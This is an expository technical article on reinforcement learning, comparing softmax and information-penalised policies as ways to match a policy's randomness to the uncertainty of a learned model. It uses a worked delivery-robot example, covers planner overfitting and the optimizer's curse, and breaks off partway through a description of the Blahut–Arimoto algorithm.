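# Matching a policy's randomness to the uncertainty of its model

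## Learned models and random policies

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward which actions to take. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent estimates from experience how its environment responds to each action and uses those estimates to compute a plan. The plan can specify one best action for each situation or assign probabilities to several. When the estimates rest on little data, the action that looks best may not be the best, so a plan that always takes it may be a poor one. As a general remedy, Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, proposed penalizing the agent for the information its actions use, so that its plan becomes random to a degree that suits the uncertainty of its model.

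### A robot at a junction

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if in each state one action has probability 1.

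The following example is invented, and its arithmetic comes from no published source. A delivery robot stands at a junction from which two corridors lead to the mail room. People and carts sometimes block a corridor. If the robot gets through, it earns a reward of 1 and the task ends; otherwise, it returns to the junction and tries again. The discount factor is 0.5, so each failed trip halves the value of a delivery. This discount is steep, but it keeps the fractions simple. The robot has tried each corridor four times, getting through three times on the left and twice on the right. Its learned model consists of those success frequencies, 0.75 and 0.5.

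To compare the corridors the robot needs action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the optimal policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. In the robot's learned model the best later choice is always left, so the value V of standing at the junction solves V = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 × V, which gives 6/7, or 0.857. Going right once and left from then on is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.857 = 0.714. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value, therefore goes left every time.

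*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) calls the task planning when the designer knows the model and learning when the model is unknown. The robot does something in between, applying a planning method to an estimated model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this "certainty equivalence", which means computing the optimal policy of the learned model as if the model were exact, then acting on it. According to the paper, a certainty-equivalent planner can start making good decisions with little data when the environment has simple dynamics but good behaviour is complicated.

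Now suppose the true rates are 0.6 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Always going left is then worth 0.75 in the real building, not the 0.857 estimated by the learned model, and always going right would have been worth 0.824. A small estimation error from four trials per corridor led the planner to choose left every time. This is an example of planner overfitting, in which a plan depends on errors in the learned model and so does worse in the real environment than a less optimised plan would.

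### Chance, belief and the toss of a coin

The robot in the example faces two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance within a known model. Even if the robot knew both rates exactly, it could not tell whether its next trip would succeed, and no amount of data would change that. The other is model uncertainty. The robot is unsure what the rates are, but this uncertainty shrinks with every trial. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) uses the common technical names, aleatoric for chance and epistemic for model uncertainty, and treats telling them apart as a central challenge for a learner. Experience should reduce epistemic uncertainty, and the learned model should reproduce aleatoric uncertainty accurately.

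A probability distribution over the unknown rates can express model uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) works through a case close to the robot's, a choice between two actions that each succeed or fail at an unknown rate. The agent's belief about each rate is a beta distribution, a two-parameter curve on the interval from 0 to 1, and each success or failure adds one to the matching parameter. If the robot starts out treating all rates as equally likely, then after its eight trials the probability that the right corridor is better is 0.262.

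An uncertain belief is different from a random policy. A robot with exactly this belief may still go left every time, and a robot that knew both rates exactly could still toss a coin at the junction. The definitions leave open whether uncertainty about the model should lead to randomness in the policy.

### Softmax, and what it costs to be decisive

The most familiar random policy is softmax, also called the Boltzmann policy. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the robot picks each corridor with equal probability, and as β grows without limit, its policy becomes greedy. The robot's two action values differ by 1/7, so at β = 7 the odds of going left are e to 1, which gives a probability of 0.731 for left and 0.269 for right.

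Murphy, who writes softmax in terms of the temperature, 1/β, compares it with ε-greedy, a cruder rule that picks at random a fixed fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the greedy action. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, ε-greedy gives the action with the higher estimate a probability of 0.95 whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 4 and 6. Softmax at a temperature of 1 responds to the size of the gap between estimates, giving that action a probability of 0.55 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

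A softmax policy does not account for how much data its action values are based on. After four trials of each corridor, the robot goes right with probability 0.269, which is close to the 0.262 probability that the right corridor is better, but only because β happens to be 7. If the robot had made 400 trips down each corridor with the same frequencies of success, its action values would be the same, and at β = 7 it would still go right 27% of the time. Yet the probability that the right corridor is better would have fallen to less than one in a billion.

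Information theory measures the randomness of a policy in a state by its entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a). With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.693 nats for an even split between two actions, 0.582 for the robot's softmax policy and 0 for a deterministic policy.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares a policy π with a reference policy ρ. It is the expected log ratio, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)), and here it measures the information required to depart from the reference. When the reference is an even split, the divergence is 0.111 nats for the robot's softmax policy and 0.693 nats for always going left.

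Free energy, a term from statistical physics, is the expected return minus 1/β times the information cost. For a single decision at β = 7, with the two action values held fixed, always going left scores 0.857 − 0.693/7 = 0.758. An even split scores 0.786, and the softmax policy scores 0.803, the highest possible. Always going left scores lower than an even split because the corridors' values differ by only 1/7, so the gain in expected return is smaller than the information term subtracted from it.

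Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. Between state and action, it is the average KL divergence of the policy from its own marginal, which is the overall frequency of each action across states. Suppose the robot visits a second junction as often as the first. If it goes left with probability 0.731 at one junction and 0.269 at the other, it goes left half the time overall, and the mutual information is 0.111 nats. If it goes left with probability 0.731 at both, the mutual information is zero, because its action reveals nothing about where it is. A fixed reference policy that goes left half the time would still give a penalty of 0.111 nats at each junction, so the choice of reference determines whether the robot is penalized for a preference that is the same at both junctions.

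### Where randomness can enter

Randomness can enter at execution, in planning or in data gathering, and evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others.

At execution, the robot computes its action values in the usual certainty-equivalent way, as though it would always choose greedily from then on, and then draws its move from the softmax distribution. In the building with true rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the policy at β = 7 is worth 0.771, slightly more than the 0.75 from always going left. If the learned model had been right, the same randomness would have lowered the value from 0.857 to 0.811, a loss more than twice the gain in the first case.

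In planning, values are calculated for an agent whose later choices will be random, so the Bellman equation uses an average over the policy instead of a maximum. For the robot at β = 7, this lowers the value of going left to 0.852 and of going right to 0.703, and slightly raises the probability of going left, to 0.739. The change is small because the robot faces only one kind of decision, but it can be large in other problems. For example, a robot that will sometimes step at random should plan a route well away from the stairs, but it might walk along their edge if it planned as if it never slipped. Arumugam and colleagues point out that, for ε-greedy policies, adding noise to the optimal plan does not generally yield the best noisy plan, which needs its own Bellman equation. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) also includes randomness in the value calculation,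 by adding to the agent's expected future costs a discounted KL penalty for departing from a simple reference policy, such as the uniform one.

Randomness during data gathering affects what an agent learns, but good results from random exploration do not show that the final policy should be random. A robot that always goes left will never discover that the right corridor is better. It could instead toss a coin for a hundred trips and then settle on one corridor. For problems where an agent has a fixed number of trials before one final choice, Murphy calls the policy that collects observations the exploration policy and the one that makes the choice the terminal policy. Off-policy learning methods can use data from any source of behaviour, including human demonstrations. In one experiment by Arumugam and colleagues, a random policy generated between 5 and 50 short runs of data, and a planner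 then computed a deterministic policy from them.

### The passage and its claims

Fox and Tishby's report is mainly about something else. Its subject is reactive agents, which have no memory and choose each action from their latest observation alone, often without seeing the full state of the world. Such agents have a reason of their own to randomise, since the best deterministic memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best random one, even when the model is perfect. The remarks on uncertain models follow in a few sentences. Both of the report's worked examples plan with models whose probabilities are known exactly, so they do not test these remarks, which amount to three claims:

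1. Deterministic policies can overfit the available data and hinder further learning.
2. Information costs fit the uncertainty of the policy to the uncertainty of the model.
3. Softmax is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform.

The claim about overfitting combines two objections: that the plan the agent carries out overfits, and that the way it gathers data hinders further learning. Fixing one problem may not help with the other. Fox and Tishby write only that deterministic policies "could" overfit, and they cite Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook.

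By far the boldest claim is Fox and Tishby's, that information costs are a principled method for "fitting the uncertainty of the policy to the uncertainty of the model". They do not prove it, but refer the reader to Rubin, Shamir and Tishby (2012). Tishby (2010), in *Ambiguity aversion and the role of information in decision making and planning*, had already announced a result in this direction, using a PAC-Bayes bound to show that the trade-off between information and value is robust to fluctuations in the rewards. Such a bound holds at once for all distributions over hypotheses, and is looser for those with a greater KL divergence from a distribution fixed before the data are seen. But robustness to errors is a weaker property than a match between the policy's uncertainty and the model's. In the example of the robot's 400 trips, nothing in the softmax policy depends on the number of trials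 when β is fixed. For the policy's randomness to follow the data, β has to change, and Fox's thesis proposes a schedule that shifts weight from simplicity to cost as learning removes uncertainty from the values.

As for softmax, the optimal policy in Fox and Tishby's framework has the form

π(a | s) = π̄(a) exp(βQ(s, a)) / Z(s),

once costs become rewards and the agent sees the state. Here π̄ is the marginal frequency of each action and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If π̄ is the same for every action it cancels, and the softmax formula remains. The algebra is sound. It does not make the two methods identical in use, however, because the Q in this formula already includes the information charges that the agent will pay later, whereas a designer who applies softmax only at execution leaves them out.

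## How a deterministic planner overfits its model

The argument that deterministic policies can overfit comes from statistics and learning theory, and it starts with the effect of picking the largest of several noisy numbers.

### The best of ten equal actions

Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and a planner estimates each with an independent normal error of mean zero and standard deviation s. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the action with the highest estimate, which is too high by 1.54 s on average because its error is the highest of the ten. With two actions the excess is 0.56 s, and with three it is 0.85 s. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that someone who always picks the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of it, even if each estimate is unbiased.

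Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures and gives a short proof. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, and that estimate is right on average. So the highest estimate averages at least the true value of the best action, and no action the planner picks can be worth more than that.

The effect depends on errors that differ between actions. Suppose two actions have equal value, and the model is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the planner picks an overestimated action 75% of the time. If the errors are always identical, it does so only half the time, and the bias disappears. A learned model that overrates every action in a state by the same amount therefore doesn't change which action the planner chooses there.

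A planner can overestimate an action without choosing badly. Among ten equally good actions, its estimate for the one it picks is 1.54 s too high, but it loses nothing because the others are no better. The overestimate shrinks when the true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three actions whose true values are evenly spaced. With no spacing, the overestimate is 0.85 s. With a spacing of s, it is 0.54 s (corrected from the 0.22 s first published), and the planner finds the best action 73% of the time. With a spacing of 2 s, the overestimate is 0.21 s and the planner finds the best action 92% of the time.

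Smith and Winkler propose a deterministic remedy that combines each estimate with a prior belief about its value, which pulls high estimates down. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, their order stays the same, so the planner makes the same choice but with a more realistic estimate of its value. The order can change if some estimates are based on less data than others. Ben-Haim objects that this remedy requires probability distributions that the planner may have no good way to obtain.

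### When a wrong choice is expensive

The harm from a noisy choice depends on how often the planner picks the wrong action and how much worse that action is. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* argues that the greedy policy suffers most when the gap in value between the best action and another is on "the order of the noise". If the gap is much larger than the noise, the planner rarely confuses the two actions. If it is much smaller, the planner often confuses them but loses almost nothing by doing so.

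The following calculation, which is not from a published source, quantifies this for two actions whose estimated values have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. The planner picks the worse action when that action's error exceeds the better action's error by more than the gap between their true values.

| True gap | Chance of picking the worse action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
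| 0.1 s | 47% | 0.05 s |
| 0.5 s | 36% | 0.18 s |
| 1 s | 24% | 0.24 s |
| 2 s | 8% | 0.16 s |
| 3 s | 2% | 0.05 s |

The loss peaks at a gap of about 1.06 s. More data make s smaller, so a gap that was once too small to distinguish from noise can pass through the range around this peak before it becomes easy to see. But the peak loss also falls in proportion to s, and for any fixed gap the expected loss never rises as data accumulate.

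The two corridors at the robot's junction have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.7. This gap is less than half the standard error of a success rate estimated from four trials. After four trials of each corridor, the worse one has the better record 25% of the time, and the two tie another 28% of the time. After 100 trials of each, the worse one has the better record only about 6% of the time.

### How backups spread the error

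An overestimate that does not change the choice is harmless in a problem with one decision, but it can still do harm in a Markov decision process, because the Bellman equation uses each state's estimated value to compute the values of actions that lead to that state.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the ten equal actions belong to a state B, where each is truly worth 0. At an earlier state A, the agent can either take a certain reward of s and stop, or move to B for no immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner values the move at 0.9 × 1.54 s = 1.39 s on average. It gives up the certain reward 76% of the time, losing s each time, even though the choice among actions at B makes no difference to its reward. *Taming the Noise* points out that an action with a large gap can look best just because it leads to a part of the state space where the estimates are highly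 biased.

The bias also accumulates along a path. If the errors are in the estimated rewards and every state offers ten equally good actions that all lead to the same next state, each step adds 1.54 s, discounted by how far ahead the step is. The total is 1.54 s/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 15.4 s when γ is 0.9 and 154 s when γ is 0.99.

A planner could instead value B by averaging the ten estimates, as though the agent would act at random there. The errors would mostly cancel, so the planner would almost never make the mistake at A. But if one of B's actions were truly worth 5 s, the average would be only 0.5 s and the planner would wrongly avoid B. Taking the maximum tends to overestimate a state's value, while averaging tends to underestimate it. G-learning, the algorithm in *Taming the Noise*, moves gradually from the average to the maximum as estimates improve.

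An agent that is still collecting data has some protection from errors that make a state look too good, because it tends to visit that state and the new data corrects its estimate. A planner with a fixed set of data can't correct its estimates this way.

### Counting the policies

Learning theory describes the same problem as a choice among whole policies. A planner that can choose from many policies is likely to find one that the errors in its model happen to favour. Restricting the choice makes this less likely, but may exclude the best policy. Arumugam and colleagues express the trade-off in a theorem. Let π be the optimal policy in the real environment, ρ the best policy in the restricted set when judged in the real environment, and ρ̂ the one that looks best in the learned model. Write V for real value and V̂ for value in the learned model. Then

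V(π) − V(ρ̂) ≤ [V(π) − V(ρ)] + 2 max |V(p) − V̂(p)|,

where the maximum runs over all policies p in the restricted set. The bracket is the cost of restricting the choice, and the last term is twice the largest error the model makes in evaluating any permitted policy.

The bound follows from splitting the loss into the part due to the restriction and the real difference in value between ρ and ρ̂. In the learned model, ρ̂ scores at least as high as ρ, so ρ can be better in reality only if the model underestimates ρ's value, overestimates ρ̂'s, or both. Each error is at most the maximum error, which gives the factor of two.

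If the rewards are known and the planner has n samples of the next state for every pair of state and action, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error term is at most

(2R_max/(1 − γ)²) √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)),

where R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of permitted policies. The logarithm comes from a standard argument. For one policy fixed in advance, the chance of a large error falls exponentially with n. To cover every policy the planner might choose, the proof adds up these chances, and keeping the sum below δ requires a margin that grows with the logarithm of their number.

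A deterministic policy picks one of |A| actions separately in each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies. Ten states and two actions allow 1,024 policies, and 100 states with four actions allow about 10^60. The logarithm of this count, |S| log |A|, grows much more slowly. There are infinitely many random policies, so PAC-Bayes bounds replace the logarithm of the count with a KL divergence.

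The bound is far too loose to predict losses in a small experiment. With ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the error term for all 1,024 policies falls to 100, the largest possible loss, only after about 272,000 samples of each state-action pair. The bound shows which factors affect the loss, but a designer can't use it to decide how far to restrict the planner.

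### Planning less far ahead

One way to restrict the planner is to give it a smaller discount factor than the one used to evaluate its policy. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies this for planners that choose deterministic policies. It considers the set of policies that could be optimal if the rewards are fixed but the transition probabilities could be anything. At a planning discount of 0 the set contains one policy, barring ties, because only the immediate reward matters. As the discount rises, the set grows without losing any policies. At a high enough discount it contains at least |A| to the power |S| − 2 policies, provided that some states offer a smaller best reward than others.

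The construction behind that last result shows why planning far ahead leaves so much room for error. For almost any policy, there are possible transitions under which following it leads permanently to the most rewarding state, while any departure leads permanently to a poorer one. If the planner weights future reward heavily enough, the policy is optimal under those transitions, however little it earns at first, so an erroneous model can make almost any policy look optimal.

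Jiang and colleagues then bound the loss by the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which is at most R_max(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)), where γ_eval is the true discount factor and γ is the one used in planning. This term falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the sampling bound above, computed with γ and the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and it rises with γ. An intermediate γ can therefore give the lowest total, and the best γ rises with the amount of data.

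They present the count of policies as the bound's novelty, but it affects the bound less than the factor 1/(1 − γ)² does. In a problem with ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, reducing the count from 1,024 to 1 lowers the square root by only 30%. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 divides 1/(1 − γ)² by 100. In the bound, a shorter horizon helps mainly because errors build up over fewer steps. Arumugam and colleagues likewise found that the shape of the bound depended little on how they estimated the count.

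The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. From any state, each action could lead to five of the ten states. For each MDP, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory had ten steps, with actions chosen at random. They estimated a model from each dataset, computed the model's optimal policy at planning discounts from 0 to 0.99, and ran each policy in the true MDP.

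For a typical MDP, the loss was lowest at an intermediate planning discount and rose toward both shorter horizons and the true discount of 0.99. The best discount increased with the amount of data, but on average it was still well below 0.99 with 50 trajectories. In a related experiment, planning further ahead always improved performance in the learned model, but in the real one it improved performance only up to a point and then reduced it, as expected from overfitting.

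Jiang and colleagues also tried choosing the discount by cross-validation, planning on part of the data and testing the plan in a model built from the rest. The loss was close to that of the best fixed discount at every dataset size. A model built from a small test set gives a biased estimate of a policy's value, but the method does use the data to choose the strength of the restriction. These experiments did not require the agent to act at random.

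The loss from planning with a short horizon depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied planning with accurate models and identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss.

### Planning for an agent that slips

Arumugam and colleagues repeated the discount experiment with the same kind of random MDP and the same dataset sizes, and again found a U-shaped loss. They then kept the discount at 0.99 and restricted the planner to ε-greedy policies. They reasoned that noise in the policy makes it harder to tailor the plan to the quirks of the learned model.

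As ε varied from 0 to 1, the loss was again lowest at an intermediate value, and the best ε fell as the number of trajectories grew. This is the closest result here to a direct test of Fox and Tishby's idea, because the best amount of randomness depended on the amount of data. However, the experiment used ε-greedy policies with no penalty for information, and the researchers found the best ε by trying all the values, not by calculating it from the model's uncertainty.

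It also matters which policy the agent executed. In the discount experiment, the planner computed a deterministic policy and the agent executed it unchanged. In the ε experiment, the planner replaced the estimated transition probabilities with "epsilon-softened" ones, but the paper does not specify whether the agent made random moves in the true MDP or always took the action that looked best in the softened model. The theory covers an agent that makes the random moves, but the results fit greedy execution better. The paper calls the plot over ε "essentially the mirror image" of the plot over the discount. At ε = 1, an agent that executed its random moves would ignore its data entirely, whereas at a discount of 0, the matching end of the other plot, the agent still takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Such different behaviour seems unlikely to produce mirror-image plots, though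 this is an inference.

If execution was greedy, the experiment shows that planning as if the agent will act randomly can help an agent that then acts deterministically. A short derivation, not taken from any published source, shows why the two plots might look alike. Suppose the softened model draws the next state from a random action, instead of the chosen one, with probability ε. This random part is the same for every action in a given state, so it cancels when the planner compares them. The chosen action's effect on later rewards then has weight γ(1 − ε) instead of γ, which is 0.69 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.3. Arumugam and colleagues raise the same possibility, that ε-greedy planning is another way to shorten the horizon.

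Their formal bounds do not explain the size of the benefit. They limit the value lost to ε-greedy behaviour to R_max ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))), which at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 is about 92 R_max out of a possible 100 R_max. The sampling term, as they state it, keeps the factor 1/(1 − γ)² whatever ε is, so noise can lower it only by reducing the number of policies that might be optimal. They estimated that number by generating random sets of transition probabilities until 5,000 in a row produced no new optimal policy, and it fell gradually as ε rose. But the bound requires a count over all possible transition probabilities, including rare ones that random generation is likely to miss.

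### Simpler policies and a lunar lander

Arumugam and colleagues changed neither the discount nor ε in their third experiment. It used Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land gently by firing one of three thrusters or none. They collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps and trained a neural network on them to predict how the craft moves. They then optimised policies inside this learned model, using policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units.

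Performance in the learned model kept improving as the policy network grew, but in the real environment, average performance over 40 runs stopped improving and began to fall after about 250 units. Limiting the size of the policy therefore also reduced overfitting.

The model had up to eight million steps to learn from, so lack of data is unlikely to be the main source of error. It was a small network, and its errors may come from what it could not represent. The planning algorithm, REINFORCE, adjusts the probabilities of actions instead of picking one action, so the policies could overfit without being deterministic. They may have become nearly deterministic during training, since a policy that can be random will not stay random unless something rewards randomness.

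### Exploited world models, 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robots and simulated control uses much larger learned models, often called world models, and calls the problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if one policy ranks above another under one model and below it under the other. The robot's learned model and the real building are such a pair, because a different corridor is better in each. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. Its results apply to sets in which every policy gives every action some chance, so ruling out deterministic policies does not remove the problem. The proof concerns only whether a reversal in ranking exists, and the loss from a reversal may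 be very small.

The measured gap between predicted and actual returns varies widely. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner tested predicted a higher return than it received, by 2.05 to 2.19 units when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. Part of this gap comes from training, which deliberately fitted the value function towards the high end of observed returns. The 10-step results also came from a wider pool of models, so the increase can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone. The study found no evidence that its gradient-based planner exploited the model more than planning by random sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It suggests that a short horizon and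 replanning at every step kept the errors from building up.

When optimisation takes a planner into unfamiliar states, an obvious remedy is to train the model on more data from those states. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how gradient-based planners propose actions unlike those in the training data, which push the model into states where its predictions are poor. Its method corrects the trajectories the planner proposes and trains the model further on them.

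Some model errors are systematic rather than random. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) tested planners whose world model was a computer program missing one rule of the environment. In 100 episodes on each of three tasks, the planner got stuck at a boundary every time and lost between 17.7 and 20.0 units of return, nearly all that was available. Whether it did worse than a purely random agent depended on the shape of the reward. Sampling bounds do not cover this kind of error, and a more random policy would still be based on the wrong rules.

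A shorter horizon is not always safer. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that received only the first observation and then relied on its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes when it planned five steps ahead and 36% when it planned thirty ahead. Letting the five-step planner observe the real outcome and replan after every step raised its success rate only to 30%. Five predicted steps gave it little guidance towards a distant target, so here the harm from restricting the plan outweighed the benefit of reducing error.

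The 2026 study closest to the question of temperature, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), examines errors in the reward. It used a reward model learned from human preferences and a planning method called MPPI, which generated 256 candidate plans around the behaviour of a policy copied from data. MPPI weights the plans by a softmax of their scores, so a lower temperature favours the highest-scoring plans more strongly. Most of the tests used the true simulator for the dynamics, so that only the reward model introduced errors.

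On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, searching harder raised the true return from 884 to 980 when the planner used the true reward, but lowered it from 480 to 262 when it used the learned reward. On the one-legged Hopper, searching harder lowered the return in both cases, so reward errors cannot fully explain the drop there. In a drawer-opening task with a reward model trained on 300 human-labelled comparisons, the planner succeeded in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but in none of the 20 runs at each temperature of 0.1 or below.

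Bakshi and Bose prove that how much damage a model's errors can do depends on how widely they vary across the candidate plans. An error common to all the plans does not change their weights, just as an error common to all the actions in a state does not change which action looks best. Their planner executes the first action of the plans' weighted average. When Bakshi and Bose instead drew a single plan at random using the same weights, the planner did worse on both HalfCheetah and the drawer.

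## Policies that pay for information, compared with softmax

In Bakshi and Bose's planner, the influence of each kind of plan depended on how often the copied policy led to it, multiplied by the exponential of its score. Fox and Tishby's proposal is based on a problem in which an agent maximises value minus a penalty for information. The solution is also a reference probability multiplied by an exponential of value.

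### From an information charge to an exponential

Take a single state in which action a has value Q(a), and a reference policy ρ that gives every action some probability. The planner looks for the policy π that maximises the free energy

Σ π(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

To find it, define the distribution

π\*(a) = ρ(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(a) exp(βQ(a)).

Taking logarithms and solving for the value gives Q(a) = (1/β)[log(π\*(a)/ρ(a)) + log Z]. With this in place of Q(a), the free energy becomes

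(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π, π\*).

Only the last term depends on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy and its score is (1/β) log Z. For the robot at β = 7, with an even split as the reference, the score is 0.803. Always going left scores 0.045 less, which is its divergence from the softmax policy (0.313 nats) divided by 7.

A uniform reference gives softmax. Still and Precup (2012) derived a Boltzmann-style rule for exploration from a similar optimisation. Any other reference tilts the policy, in effect adding (1/β) log ρ(a) to each action's value, so the tilt fades as β grows. If the robot's reference went right nine times in ten, then at β = 7 its policy would go left with probability 0.232, compared with 0.731 under softmax, even though left has the higher value.

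When one decision follows another, the agent incurs a charge at every step, and the value of a state has to include the charges still to come. The best score in a state takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ ρ(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)).

*Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) uses this method to model financial markets and describes the result as a soft relaxation of the Bellman optimality equation. It adds that a designer can tune the strength of the information penalty to handle noisy data better.

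As β approaches 0, V(s) approaches the average of the action values under the reference policy, and the agent follows that policy. As β grows without limit, V(s) approaches the highest action value, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation. An action that has probability zero under the reference policy keeps probability zero at every β, however valuable it is.

A planner can solve the two equations by starting from any guess for V and applying them repeatedly. The error in V is never larger than the largest error in the action values, and the discount factor shrinks it on every pass, so the guesses converge to a single solution. For the robot at β = 7, the solution gives left a value of 0.849 and right a value of 0.698, so the robot goes left with probability 0.742. Softmax at execution gave 0.731, and averaging over random later choices without penalizing them gave 0.739. The penalty for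 later choices lowers the value of the right corridor more, because that corridor more often sends the robot back to choose again.

The soft value also reduces the overestimate that comes from taking a maximum. Suppose the estimates for the ten equally good actions have errors of standard deviation s. If the reference is uniform and βs is well below 1, the average error of the soft value is about 0.45βs² (a short calculation, not from a published source). At β = 0.5/s that is 0.22 s, compared with 1.54 s for the maximum. With a fixed reference, this benefit depends on choosing β to suit s.

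### INFO-RL and its mazes

Rubin, Shamir and Tishby, whom Fox and Tishby cite for the link between a policy's uncertainty and its model's, built a planning algorithm called INFO-RL on these equations. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* (Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. In each state, the algorithm penalises the policy by its KL divergence from a default policy. The sum of the expected penalties over the whole route is the control information, I. The algorithm minimises I − βV, where V is the expected total reward, which is equivalent to maximising V − I/β. It takes an MDP and a value of β as inputs, but not the amount of data used to estimate the MDP.

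Running the algorithm at many values of β traces a curve of the highest reward attainable for each amount of control information. At one end the agent follows the default blindly, and at the other it takes whichever shortest route needs the least control information. Control information adds up along a route, so the total depends on the route's length. In the 5 × 5 grid of *A space of goals*, each action along the lower edge adds one bit, because the agent is certain to take an action that the default takes half the time.

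*Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, by Tishby and Polani, gives the example of an agent that starts in the lower left corner of a maze and loses 1 for every step until it reaches a target in the upper right. At small β its policy is almost a random walk, which eventually reaches the target but takes a long time. As β rises, its moves become more definite and its routes shorter. Always moving in one direction would use the agent's position as little as a random walk does, but would never reach the target. So even though the planner knows the maze's layout exactly, randomness helps the agent get around when it makes little use of its position.

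Tishby and Polani's information penalty differs from INFO-RL's in two ways. It includes a second term for how far each action's distribution over next states departs from uniform, and it compares the policy's actions with the policy's own average over all states, weighted equally. Their iterations converged to a single policy at every finite β, but they left a proof of convergence to later work. In a recorded talk on INFO-RL, *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Tishby showed a simple maze and a more complex one and listed a global convergence theorem.

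Most simulations use a uniform default policy. Lancia and colleagues used a habit instead when they analyzed an earlier experiment, in which volunteers followed a marked route through a virtual maze five times and then had to find their way between landmarks. One group could take any route, while the other was told to take a shortcut. The default policy followed the trained route wherever there was one and was uniform elsewhere. About a third of the people who could take any route came very close to the best curve, compared with about a quarter of the shortcut group, even though the shortcut group walked shorter routes on average.

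The result depends heavily on the default policy. Walking the trained route backwards was penalized as a large departure from habit, and Lancia and colleagues concede that so large a penalty is not necessarily plausible. Always going north incurs no penalty if the default is also to go north, but a substantial one if the default is random. Someone has to supply the default, and in many problems there is no habit to base it on.

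### Optimising the reference

Fox and Tishby make the reference part of the optimisation. Suppose state s occurs with probability p(s) and all states share one reference ρ. The average charge then splits into two parts:

Σ p(s) KL(π(· | s), ρ) = I(S; A) + KL(π̄, ρ).

Here I(S; A) is the mutual information between state and action, and π̄ is the policy's marginal. Only the last term depends on ρ, and it is zero when ρ equals π̄. This choice of reference therefore minimizes the penalty, leaving only the mutual information.

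As at the robot's two junctions, a preference that is the same everywhere then incurs no penalty. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) gives the example of a novice tennis player who swings the same way whatever the ball's spin. The penalty rises as a player distinguishes more kinds of ball and responds differently to each. A fixed reference does not isolate this quantity. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes*, write that KL control does not directly address the rate of information transfer, and they derive a separate Bellman equation for information to combine with the one for value.

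The policy now depends on the reference and the reference on the policy. For a single decision with known state frequencies, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory finds both by alternating two updates:

1. Given the reference, set π(a | s) proportional to ρ(a) exp(βQ(s, a)).
2. Given the policy, set ρ(a) = Σ p(s) π(a | s).

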